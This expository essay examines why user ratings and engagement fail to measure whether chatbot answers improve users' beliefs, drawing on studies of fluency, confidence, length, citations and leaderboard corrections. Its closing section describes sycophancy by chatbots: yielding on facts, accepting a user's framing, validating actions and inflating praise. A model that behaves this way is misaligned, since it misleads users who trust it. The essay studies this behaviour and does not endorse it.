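# Why user satisfaction and engagement fail to track epistemic benefit

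## What ratings, engagement and epistemic benefit each measure

Companies that run search engines and chatbots want to know whether the answers are good, but they can't check them all by hand. So they treat high ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and engagement, such as a return visit the following week, as signs of a good answer. Neither measures whether users' beliefs are more accurate than before they asked.

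Epistemic benefit is the name for that missing quantity. It means an improvement in what a user believes or understands, with the truth, and not the user's feelings, as the yardstick. Researchers can put two parts of it into numbers. Belief accuracy is how close a person's stated beliefs are to the correct answers. Calibration is the match between confidence and success: of all the claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 70% confidence, about 70% are true. A person can have one without the other. Someone who guesses her way through a true-or-false quiz, and says each time that she is 50% sure, is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about the subject. Someone who gets nine out of ten right while claiming to be certain of all ten knows a lot and is overconfident. (The Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, penalizes both faults in a single number.)

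To measure either, a researcher has to ask users what they believe, preferably before and after they read the answer, and has to know the correct answer. This is slow and expensive, so product teams collect proxies instead, which are quantities that stand in for the one that matters.

### The signals that products collect

A rating is a user's explicit judgment of an answer. The simplest kind is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a tool that lets people donate their chatbot conversations to researchers. Users can rate each reply as they chat or rate the whole conversation later. A single thumbs-down on a long conversation doesn't show which reply went wrong.

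Scores on a scale work much the same way, and what they measure depends heavily on the wording of the question. In 2017 Amazon ran the Alexa Prize, a contest between chatbots that owners of its Echo speakers could talk to. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) reports that users ended a conversation by rating, from 1 to 5, how much they would like to speak with that bot again. That question suits a contest in small talk, but a bot could earn a 5 without saying anything true.

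In a pairwise choice, the user sees two answers side by side and picks one. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models, collects these votes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* that many people regard its scores as a reliable reflection of what users prefer. But a vote records only which answer the user prefers, and a user can prefer one without knowing enough to tell which is correct.

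Engagement covers what users do, such as clicking, spending time on a page or sending messages, which the product logs without asking them. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) explains that search companies like this data because it costs nothing extra to collect and is far more plentiful than explicit judgments, which users seldom give because doing so interrupts them. Retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, takes longer to measure. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, call it a lagging signal that can show that someone was dissatisfied but not why.

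People rarely rate an assistant's responses. Nam and her co-authors analysed logs from a sample of 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in 2025, about 36,000 turns of conversation in all. The programmers gave a thumb rating on roughly 200 of those turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. The researchers think this is because people at work have little reason to stop and grade the assistant. The rated turns may not resemble the rest.

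Engagement doesn't have that gap, but it is much harder to interpret. In the same logs, conversations in which the programmers sounded frustrated averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for the pleased ones and 4 for the neutral ones. In the Alexa Prize data, longer conversations tended to contain more approval. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* reports a moderate positive correlation between the length of a conversation and the number of turns in which the user expressed approval, and recommends length as an easy-to-collect signal for training. Part of that correlation arises because longer conversations have more room for approving remarks. A message count does not distinguish a programmer stuck on a bug from someone enjoying a chat with a smart speaker.

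### Why the user is badly placed to judge

People who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to judge the response. Economists studied this problem long before chatbots. A buyer can inspect clothes before paying for them and judge a restaurant meal after eating it, but cannot properly assess some goods even after purchase. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these credence goods. Car repairs are the standard example. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can tell afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. A driver knows that her car starts after the repair, but not whether it needed the new part.

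Sellers seem to provide different services to expert buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also differ from other patients in their health, so unnecessary surgery may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is about what one would expect if patients who can check the advice get better advice.

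An answer to a factual question is harder to judge than a car repair, because the car owner at least finds out whether the car runs. Someone who asks whether a food supplement interferes with a medicine may go years without anything happening that would expose a wrong answer, yet the product prompts her to rate it within seconds. The comparison is loose in that the economists were writing about fraud by sellers who profit from prescribing too much, while a chatbot need not gain anything from a mistake. But the buyer's ignorance is common to both cases, and it is enough to make the rating unreliable.

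### How users rate, and what they miss

When people do rate a product, they tend to rate it generously. In December 2024 and January 2025, Liu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to chat for 10 to 15 minutes with one of six models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek families. Another model then interviewed each worker. It asked whether the chatbot had understood the request, met the need and been credible, what the worker thought of it in general, how it could improve, and how satisfied the worker was on a scale from 1 to 5. After the researchers filtered out poor sessions, 1,206 remained.

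The average score was 4.58, nine tenths of the way up its scale. A program also graded the workers' own words as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3), and their general remarks averaged 1.97, about halfway up that scale. The two measures were only weakly correlated across users, and the models ranked differently on each. Of the six models, Llama 3 got the highest score (4.71) but the second-worst general remarks (1.80), while DeepSeek-R1 got the lowest score (4.38) but the second-best remarks (2.06).

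Some of this gap may come from the method. Asking people what could be better will draw complaints even from satisfied users, and the program's grades for general remarks matched human grades only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The workers, mostly white Americans in their twenties to forties, don't represent all users. Liu and colleagues suspect that people don't reason much when they pick a number, which fits the many perfect fives in their data. The interviews can't show how the chatbots affected anyone's beliefs, because they also record opinions, though more considered ones.

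A more direct test is to give people answers with known errors and see what they notice. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, did this with 560 people in the United States. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and had models write three answers to each, one correct, one with a minor error and one with a major error. Each participant read nine answers, three of each type, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. One group saw only the questions and answers, a second also saw three fixed Google results for each question, and a third ran their own searches. At the end, everyone rated the model on qualities such as reliability, likability and whether they would use it again.

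| Group | Correct answer | Minor error | Major error | Opinion of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Fixed search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

People without search results rated correct answers highest and major errors lowest. But a minor error lowered an answer's rating by only a third of a point, and answers with major errors were rated at the exact midpoint of the scale, as a reader who had no idea might rate them. For people who searched themselves, the gap between correct answers and minor errors widened to about 0.7 points. Even then, they rated minor errors on the "accurate" side of the midpoint, although about nine in ten of the searches turned up a correct answer. The researchers had also told participants to judge accuracy, and someone asking a chatbot an everyday question is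 probably paying less attention.

The last column shows a problem with relying on ratings. The groups with search results were better at spotting errors but had a lower opinion of the model. Six of the nine answers they read were wrong, so their lower opinion was better informed. The drop was only about 0.2 points, and Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may reflect the extra reading, which paid participants had no personal reason to welcome. But a company that tested search results on user opinion alone would have found that they made its product look worse, and might well have dropped the feature.

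### When a rating is informative

Users' judgments are still useful when they can check the answer themselves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a customer who can do the diagnosis himself may face no credence problem, and the same is true of some questions. A programmer who asks why her code won't compile can run the suggested fix a minute later. One of the Google programmers wrote back, "Thanks, that fixed the build error", and there is little reason to doubt it. A user who asks whether a restaurant is open on Mondays finds out when she gets there. Her rating is useful if she gives it after the trip, but if she gives it as soon as the answer appears, she is rating the wording.

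The best recent evidence that user feedback contains useful information comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They studied follow-up messages in real conversations where users corrected the chatbot, complained or rephrased their request, and had models revise the earlier answer with and without the user's message. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the message and 89% with it, while a small model fixed it in 26% and 53%. So users had noticed faults that the models often couldn't find on their own. Automated judges were a poor substitute for users. In the real conversations where only the large model's revision with the message had fixed the fault, the judge model preferred that revision just 34% of the time.

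Those percentages are rough, because a model did the scoring and agreed with a human checker on the real conversations only slightly more often than chance. The feedback was also much more detailed than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since users had written out what was wrong. Only 47.9% of the messages concerned something that would matter to everyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected taste or circumstance, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. The larger limit is that people correct only the faults they notice, so the ones they miss, like most of the minor errors in the search experiment, produce no message.

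Quick checks also miss errors they don't test for. One error that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted for a separate experiment was a database command for deleting inactive accounts, with the condition that limits it to inactive accounts removed. The command would run without an error message and delete every user. Nam and colleagues say of their own data that a programmer may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one he doesn't understand.

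In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks Tomas, who is packing for a winter hike, how likely it is that alcohol lowers the body's core temperature in the cold. He says 50%. He then asks a chatbot whether a flask of brandy will help him keep warm. In a short, friendly reply, it wrongly says that brandy gets the blood moving and warms the body from the inside. Tomas clicks the thumbs-up. On the hike he drinks some and feels warmer, because alcohol widens the blood vessels near the skin, which also makes the body lose heat. The only check available to him therefore seems to confirm the chatbot's claim. A week later he returns to ask the chatbot about boots. When the researcher repeats her question, he says 10%. Alcohol does lower core temperature, so his estimate has moved 40 points in the wrong direction, while the product has recorded a positive rating and a return visit.

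## Ease of reading mistaken for truth and for learning

The chatbot's reply about brandy was wrong, but it was easy to read, and that alone may have made it more convincing. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Readers usually attribute it to something without noticing that they do so. They may take it as a sign that a statement is true, that its writer knows the subject, or that they have now learned it. Each of these conclusions would raise their rating of an answer, even though the ease may have a different cause.

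Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list contrast with the background, legible handwriting and typefaces, clear audio and a familiar accent among the things that make a message easier to process. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, add repetition, rhyme and coherence, and note that people seem unable to tell these sources of ease apart. Ease also makes people like things more (Wänke and Hansen, 2015, *Relative Processing Fluency*), so a thumbs-up could reflect either liking or belief.

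### Legibility and repetition

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out well, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance, and the highly visible ones significantly more often.

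The colour of a geographical statement has no bearing on whether it is true, so the result is good evidence that ease of reading can influence belief by itself. The effect was small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.13), but the difference in readability was also slight, since even the yellow statements were readable. A clear paragraph and a clumsy one probably differ more in ease of reading than the coloured statements did, but an experiment on coloured text can't show how much larger the effect on belief would be.

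Repetition has a stronger effect on how true a statement seems. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino played people forty statements, some true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some false (the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947), and asked them to rate each from 1, definitely false, to 7, definitely true. In a later session the participants heard twenty of the statements again, mixed with twenty new ones, and gave the repeated ones higher ratings. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies of it in 2010 and estimated its size at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49).

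Someone who remembers hearing a claim before may reasonably count the earlier occasion as corroboration. But Reber and Unkelbach describe evidence that repetition also makes statements seem truer when people don't recognize them, and in that case the ease of processing them must explain the effect. In an experiment by Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992), participants heard some statements in a man's voice and some in a woman's, and the researchers told them that everything one of the two said was false. Later the participants were still more likely to judge that speaker's statements true than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements still felt familiar. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found a similar effect without repetition. Readers judged an aphorism more likely to be true when it rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when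 it ended in "flock conjointly".

People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In 2007 Unkelbach trained participants on statements that were obviously true or false. For one group, every easily legible statement was false and every faint one true. When this group then judged obscure claims, they believed the hard-to-read ones more. The reversal carried over to repetition, so that they believed repeated claims less than new ones. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that such a reversal is harder to produce when the training itself uses repetition. So people learn to link ease with truth from experience, and could in principle unlearn it. Unkelbach's participants could do so because they knew which training statements were true, but someone asking a chatbot about drug interactions usually doesn't know which answers are true.

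Habit might weaken the effect of ease on judged truth, even without training. Hansen and colleagues found in 2008 that this effect was strongest when the ease was unexpected, for example when a very legible statement followed several moderately legible ones. People who read only polished answers may therefore stop noticing the polish. This is a guess, because the experiments used lists of short statements, while a chatbot user may read paragraphs of similar prose every day for months.

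### The fluent lecturer

Ease can also mislead people about how much they have learned. A student who follows a lecture without effort may assume she will remember it. In 2013 Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney compared a fluent lecture with a halting one that had the same content. Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but they had not.

Later studies mostly agree that fluent instruction raises students' confidence, but they are less settled on whether it improves learning. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the result stated in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues had one instructor record a 22-minute lecture in different styles, and they write that perceptions of fluency often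 mislead students about how much they have learned. But Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, report that a fluent lecturer can also improve actual learning. This isn't surprising, since a halting speaker is harder to follow and easier to tune out. Together, these studies suggest that fluency raises confidence more dependably than it raises test scores. A company that measures only how confident or satisfied its users feel could not tell whether they had also learned more.

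### Student evaluations of teaching

Universities face the same problem on a larger scale. Nearly all North American universities ask students to rate their teachers, usually in the last weeks of a course, and many use the average ratings in decisions about hiring, pay and promotion. They assume that students learn more from teachers they rate highly.

Researchers usually test whether student ratings track learning with a multisection study. A university splits a large course into parallel sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same outline and final exam. Researchers then check whether the sections that rated their teachers highest also did best on the exam. Cohen combined 68 of these studies in 1981 and found a correlation of .43 between ratings and achievement. He concluded that students are fairly good at telling teachers apart by how much they learned from them, and defenders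 of student ratings have cited him ever since.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that most of the original studies were very small. Many covered ten or fewer sections, so few that chance can produce almost any correlation. Two introductory psychology courses, each with five sections, produced correlations of .89 and −.80. A small study needs a very large correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so the small studies that get published tend to be those with large, favorable correlations. Cohen had given every study the same weight regardless of size. The largest study in the 2017 meta-analysis, with 190 sections of a microeconomics course, found a correlation of .04.

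They then ran a new analysis of 97 multisection studies from 51 articles, looking separately at the 34 that took account of students' prior knowledge or ability. This matters because students mostly weren't assigned to sections at random, and a section full of strong students might score well whoever taught it.

| Studies | Average correlation (95% interval) | After correction for small-study bias (95% interval) |
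|---|---|---|
| All 97 | .23 (.16 to .31) | .12 (.03 to .21) |
| The 34 that adjusted for prior knowledge or ability | .16 (−.02 to .32) | −.06 (−.17 to .07) |

A correlation of .12 means that ratings account for about 1% of the variation in exam results between sections. In the better-controlled studies, the corrected correlation can't be distinguished from zero.

Fluency can't fully explain this. Uttl and colleagues mention that students' satisfaction may also depend on their grades, on whether the course was compulsory and on whether they like the teacher's accent or looks. The design may also understate students' ability to detect good teaching, because teachers who follow the same outline towards the same exam may differ little in how much they teach. Still, students' ratings predict exam results weakly at best, even though students spend a whole term with a teacher and get marked work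 back along the way, whereas a chatbot user has only one answer and a few seconds to judge it.

### When ease is a fair cue

Judging a statement true because it is easy to process can be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit using the philosopher Alvin Goldman's test, which counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it gives true answers more often than chance. They offer several reasons to think that relying on fluency meets this standard. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and many possible wrong ones, so unless a particular error catches on, people will hear the right figure more often and find it more familiar. True statements also fit together, and coherent material is easier to process. And people mostly say what they believe. Experimenters tend to remove these advantages by making repetition unrelated to truth, which makes a useful habit look like a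 bias. Reber and Unkelbach accept that advertising and political campaigns are exceptions.

They support the argument with a calculation. Suppose that 90% of the fluent statements a person meets are true, and that he judges 60% of fluent statements true, about the rate in one of Unkelbach's experiments. He will be right about 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of them, which is better than chance. But the calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, which weakens the defence. Under that assumption, fluency is no evidence that a statement is true, and the person does better than chance only because most of what he hears is true.

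Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. The odds that a fluent statement is true are the odds that it was true before anyone considered its fluency, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a true statement is fluent ÷ chance that a false statement is fluent)

If true statements are fluent more often than false ones, the ratio of those two rates is above 1 and ease of reading is evidence of truth. The argument about the pyramid is that the ratio is above 1, but in the calculation it is exactly 1.

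For written text, people used to have a good reason to expect a ratio above 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, point out that before generative AI, writing articulate prose took education and editing, so polish was an imperfect sign of competence. In an invented example, people answer 100 questions on a forum, and 60 of the answers are true. Writers who know the subject tend to write better, so 48 of the 60 true answers are polished, compared with only 16 of the 40 false ones. A chatbot then answers the same 100 questions. It also gets 60 right, but all 100 of its answers are polished.

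| | Polished true answers | Polished false answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a polished answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 48 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 2 | 75% |
| Chatbot | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 1 | 60% |

On the forum, 60% of answers are true, but a polished answer has a 75% chance of being true and a badly written one has a one in three chance. With the chatbot, polish leaves the chance at 60%. A reader who trusts polish as much as she did on the forum will be 75% confident in answers that are true 60% of the time, so her calibration gets worse even though the chatbot's answers are as accurate overall as the forum's.

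A good chatbot may be right far more often than a forum. If 95 of its 100 answers are true, a reader who believes them all will be right 95% of the time, and Reber and Unkelbach's argument from mostly true surroundings applies in full. That is a good reason to use the chatbot, but it doesn't make her ratings more informative, because the five false answers read as well as the rest and she has no reason to mark them down.

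The ratio could even fall below 1 where the truth is complicated. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), on AI translation, raises the possibility of a trade-off between making a difficult source readable and staying faithful to it. If this trade-off exists, readers may find the less faithful version more credible.

### Tests with AI-written text

The cleanest test of whether easier reading increases belief would have a model write the same claims smoothly and clumsily, then ask readers how much they believe each version. Several recent experiments come close, including one in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), in which AI systems passed scientific text along a chain and readers compared the original with the version at step 101. Readers rated the later version 0.5 to 1.0 points more credible on a 7-point scale, whether the original was hedged or assertive, but their stated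 intentions to act on it did not rise correspondingly. The chain also made hedged text sound more certain, so stated confidence may explain part of the gain in credibility.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revised scientific abstracts written by humans or by AI. They were more confident in their edits when they started from an AI draft, but most of that difference disappeared after accounting for how readable they found the abstract. When the source of the drafts was undisclosed, reviewers were no more likely to accept the abstracts that began as AI drafts. These results fit the lecturer experiments well, but the researchers measured how readable people found the text without varying it, and people who feel confident may also call a text readable.

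Users can also pick up an AI tool's polished language. *Diptych* (2026) describes a tool that helps people who produce music compare their work with a reference track. After using it, people wrote longer judgments with more technical terms, such as stereo width and compression, but expert support for those judgments did not rise to match. A user who has picked up these terms may well feel that the tool has taught her something.

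AI-written text isn't always easier to read, however. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that articles by language models were more complex than human ones and expressed less certainty. The likelihood-ratio argument requires only that AI's false answers read as well as its true ones, not that AI text be unusually pleasant to read.

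Zhang and colleagues tested that condition by varying the accuracy of equally polished summaries. They wrote fabricated summaries, one of them about silk production under a fictional "Hua Dynasty", and matched them to accurate ones in length, tone and scholarly style. They asked 81 people without expertise in the topics to rate how factual the summaries were, from 0 to 10. When participants saw only the text, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the accurate summary 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .43). One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". The comparison is flawed because these fabrications were about silk and matcha, while the accurate summary was about quantum computing, which may have seemed less believable.

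The same people did much better when a sidebar showed how many of the claims had been verified, rating accurate summaries 8.08 and fabrications 3.93. But the researchers had set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right. When they ran their automatic version on 200 answers from a language model, its scores separated false answers from true ones barely better than guessing (0.535, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

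## Confident, long and heavily cited answers

A confident tone, greater length and more citations can also raise an answer's rating without making it more accurate. Each can be a fair sign of quality, because people who know a subject often sound sure of it, a longer answer has room for more information, and a citation gives the reader something to check. But a language model can produce all three for a false claim as easily as for a true one, so they may lose their value as evidence, as polished prose does.

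### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and Wake Forest University (2001) reported that two thirds would rather hire that adviser. The students also thought that the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often.

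In fact the two advisers were right equally often. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, explain that both always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and that the overconfident one simply added 15 percentage points. They also point out that the students' preference may not have been a simple mistake. Suppose a stock has a 65% chance of rising, and the advisers say 65% and 80%. If it rises, the overconfident adviser was closer, and this happens 65% of the time. The Brier score shows what the extra confidence costs:

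| | Adviser who says 65% | Adviser who says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error if the stock rises | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Squared error if it falls | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Average over many such stocks | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The overconfident adviser does no better than someone who knows nothing and says 50% about every stock, who would also average 0.25. But a student who kept a mental tally of which adviser was closer would favour the overconfident one. People who rate a chatbot one answer at a time could easily favour overconfident answers in the same way.

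### When advisers turn out to be wrong

Sah and colleagues then ran their own experiments to test whether confidence still makes advisers more credible when people learn who was right. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, and accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $100. A fictional adviser then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged about 95% for the confident advisers and 30% for the unsure ones, and participants could revise their guess. Some advisers were right on all five photographs and others were wrong on all five. Afterwards, participants rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

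In the second experiment, with 377 people, one group learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been. That group gave its lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong (2.39), compared with 2.98 for those who were unsure and wrong. Accurate advisers scored above 4 whether or not they sounded sure. So confidence can lower an adviser's ratings, but only if the listener finds out about the errors.

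A second group, which got no feedback, rated confident advisers somewhat higher than unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20), and accuracy made no difference to the ratings. Confidence had a much larger effect on their beliefs. On average, they moved their estimates 93% of the way to the advice when the adviser was confident, compared with 60% when the adviser was unsure. A company that looked only at the ratings would have missed most of the adviser's influence.

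Participants in the last group could give up one lottery ticket to get feedback, when a perfect guess earned two. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Chatbot users are usually in a similar position. They can check an answer, but checking takes time, and a confident answer gives them less reason to do it.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

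In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, or no instruction about tone. They asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the answers, and checked a subset themselves as a stand-in for experts.

| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
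|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, yet crowdworkers found the fewest in them, even though they had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The models date from 2023 and were much weaker than today's, so the error rates are out of date. The crowdworkers' tendency to miss errors in assertive answers is less likely to have changed, since it concerns people rather than models.

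Some of the results have other explanations. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. A separate group's ratings of overall quality correlated strongly with how assertive an answer sounded (0.68), perhaps partly because good answers sound assertive.

In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers next to the wrong question. The mismatch made the answers less relevant but their facts no less true, yet raters marked more factual errors in them. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their judgment of the facts, so a confident tone could affect that judgment by improving the impression.

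Users can misjudge a model's accuracy even when nobody has manipulated its tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their own answers with the confidence of people who read those answers and the accompanying explanations. The models had a lower expected calibration error than the readers. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. On multiple-choice questions the models were somewhat overconfident, and people also overestimated the models' accuracy. So the models' confidence carried useful information about when they were likely to be wrong, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey it to readers.

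### Whether hedging costs ratings

A chatbot may be able to admit doubt without lowering its ratings, depending on how it expresses that doubt. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one outcome more likely than another.

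When participants chose directly between advisers, most leaned towards those who included uncertainty in their advice, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was that people disliked a confident-seeming adviser adding "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later reported that in all but one of their studies, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when the forecast included a confidence interval.

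This is consistent with the stock experiments. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave percentages, and the students preferred the more extreme ones, whereas Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with advice that sounded certain. If their results carry over to chatbots, "I'm not sure, but I think it's safe" would lower a rating, while "there's roughly an 80% chance that it's safe" might not. The second answer is also more useful to the reader if the 80% is well calibrated. But people know that nobody can be certain about a forecast, and they may be less forgiving of a percentage when they ask a chatbot a question with a settled answer.

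### Length and formatting

People also tend to prefer longer answers. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Raters seem to care less about accuracy than length. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved language models' judgments but did not significantly improve crowdworkers'.

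This is a problem for sites that rank models by users' votes, because a model can climb the ranking by writing more. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024), a post by the group behind Chatbot Arena, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. When LMSYS corrected the ranking for length and for Markdown formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type, the order of the models changed. LMSYS concluded that style had a strong effect on the leaderboard.

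Such corrections usually build on the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each model from its wins and losses. The site adds a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference in length)

The site estimates the models' strengths and β together from all the votes, with a separate term for markdown, and then ranks the models by strength alone. In effect, the corrected ranking estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long and similarly formatted.

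For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a section to Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, and collected about 12,000 votes in the spring of 2025. The coefficient (β) for users' preference for longer answers was 0.334, with length measured on a normalized scale rather than in words. If two models are equally strong and one answer is a full unit longer on that scale, it wins about 58% of the time instead of 50%. This is about 58 points on the Elo scale, which many leaderboards use. The preference was less than half as strong for simple factual questions (0.156), where users presumably just want the fact.

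In an invented example, model X beats model Y in 56% of votes, and X's answers are one unit longer. X's log-odds of winning are 0.24, but the extra length adds 0.33, so the difference in strength without it is −0.09. If the answers were equally long, X would win 48% of the time and rank below Y.

Other sites have widened the correction. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, since people may rate a model lower for answering slowly. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has added emoji and positive sentiment, but warns that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. Longer answers may also be better because they cover more, and the correction removes that advantage along with the effect of padding. It also doesn't help voters spot errors.

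### Citations

Citations should help, because they let a reader check a claim whatever its tone or length. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested the citations in four products that answered questions in prose with links to web pages. They measured citation recall, the share of statements that the citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. People found the answers fluent and useful, but the answers often contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations.

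Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. A copied sentence will match its source, but it may not quite answer the question. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, and AI search has changed a good deal since 2023.

The Search Arena votes are more recent and come from people who asked their own questions. Answers with more citations won more often (β = 0.209). To test whether the content of the citations mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported their claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Between otherwise equal answers, a one-unit advantage in either kind on the normalized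 scale corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect.

This doesn't prove that adding irrelevant links to an answer would win votes, because the analysis is correlational and answers with many citations may be better in ways it didn't capture. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false, since some of these claims were inferences that strayed only slightly from the source. Still, readers can't tell whether a link supports a claim without taking the time to click on it, just as participants in the weight-guessing experiment had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback.

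After adjusting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues also found that voters slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia. They read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for news. Those are sensible reasons to prefer another source, but they have little to do with reliability.

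Voters also respond to content. Miroyan and colleagues entered one model in the general Chatbot Arena, with and without web search, and hid the citations. The 544 votes were split nearly evenly, with 143 wins for the version with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. But on factual questions voters preferred the version with search, which typically gave more precise dates, names and figures. The votes don't show whether those details were correct.

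## Why people rate agreement as quality

Agreement, unlike length, tone or citations, depends on the reader, because a reply that confirms one user's opinion may contradict another's. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the evidence warrants. Telling a user she is right when she is right isn't sycophancy, so a sycophantic chatbot and an honest one can give her the same reply. They differ when she is wrong, and she may well prefer the sycophantic one.

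### Forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy takes several forms. A chatbot may yield on facts, dropping a correct answer because the user objects. It may accept the user's framing, giving someone who asks how to deal with a jealous sister tips on jealousy without asking whether the sister is jealous. It may validate something the user has done, such as reading a friend's messages. Or it may praise the user's work, judging a poem more favorably once she says she likes it.

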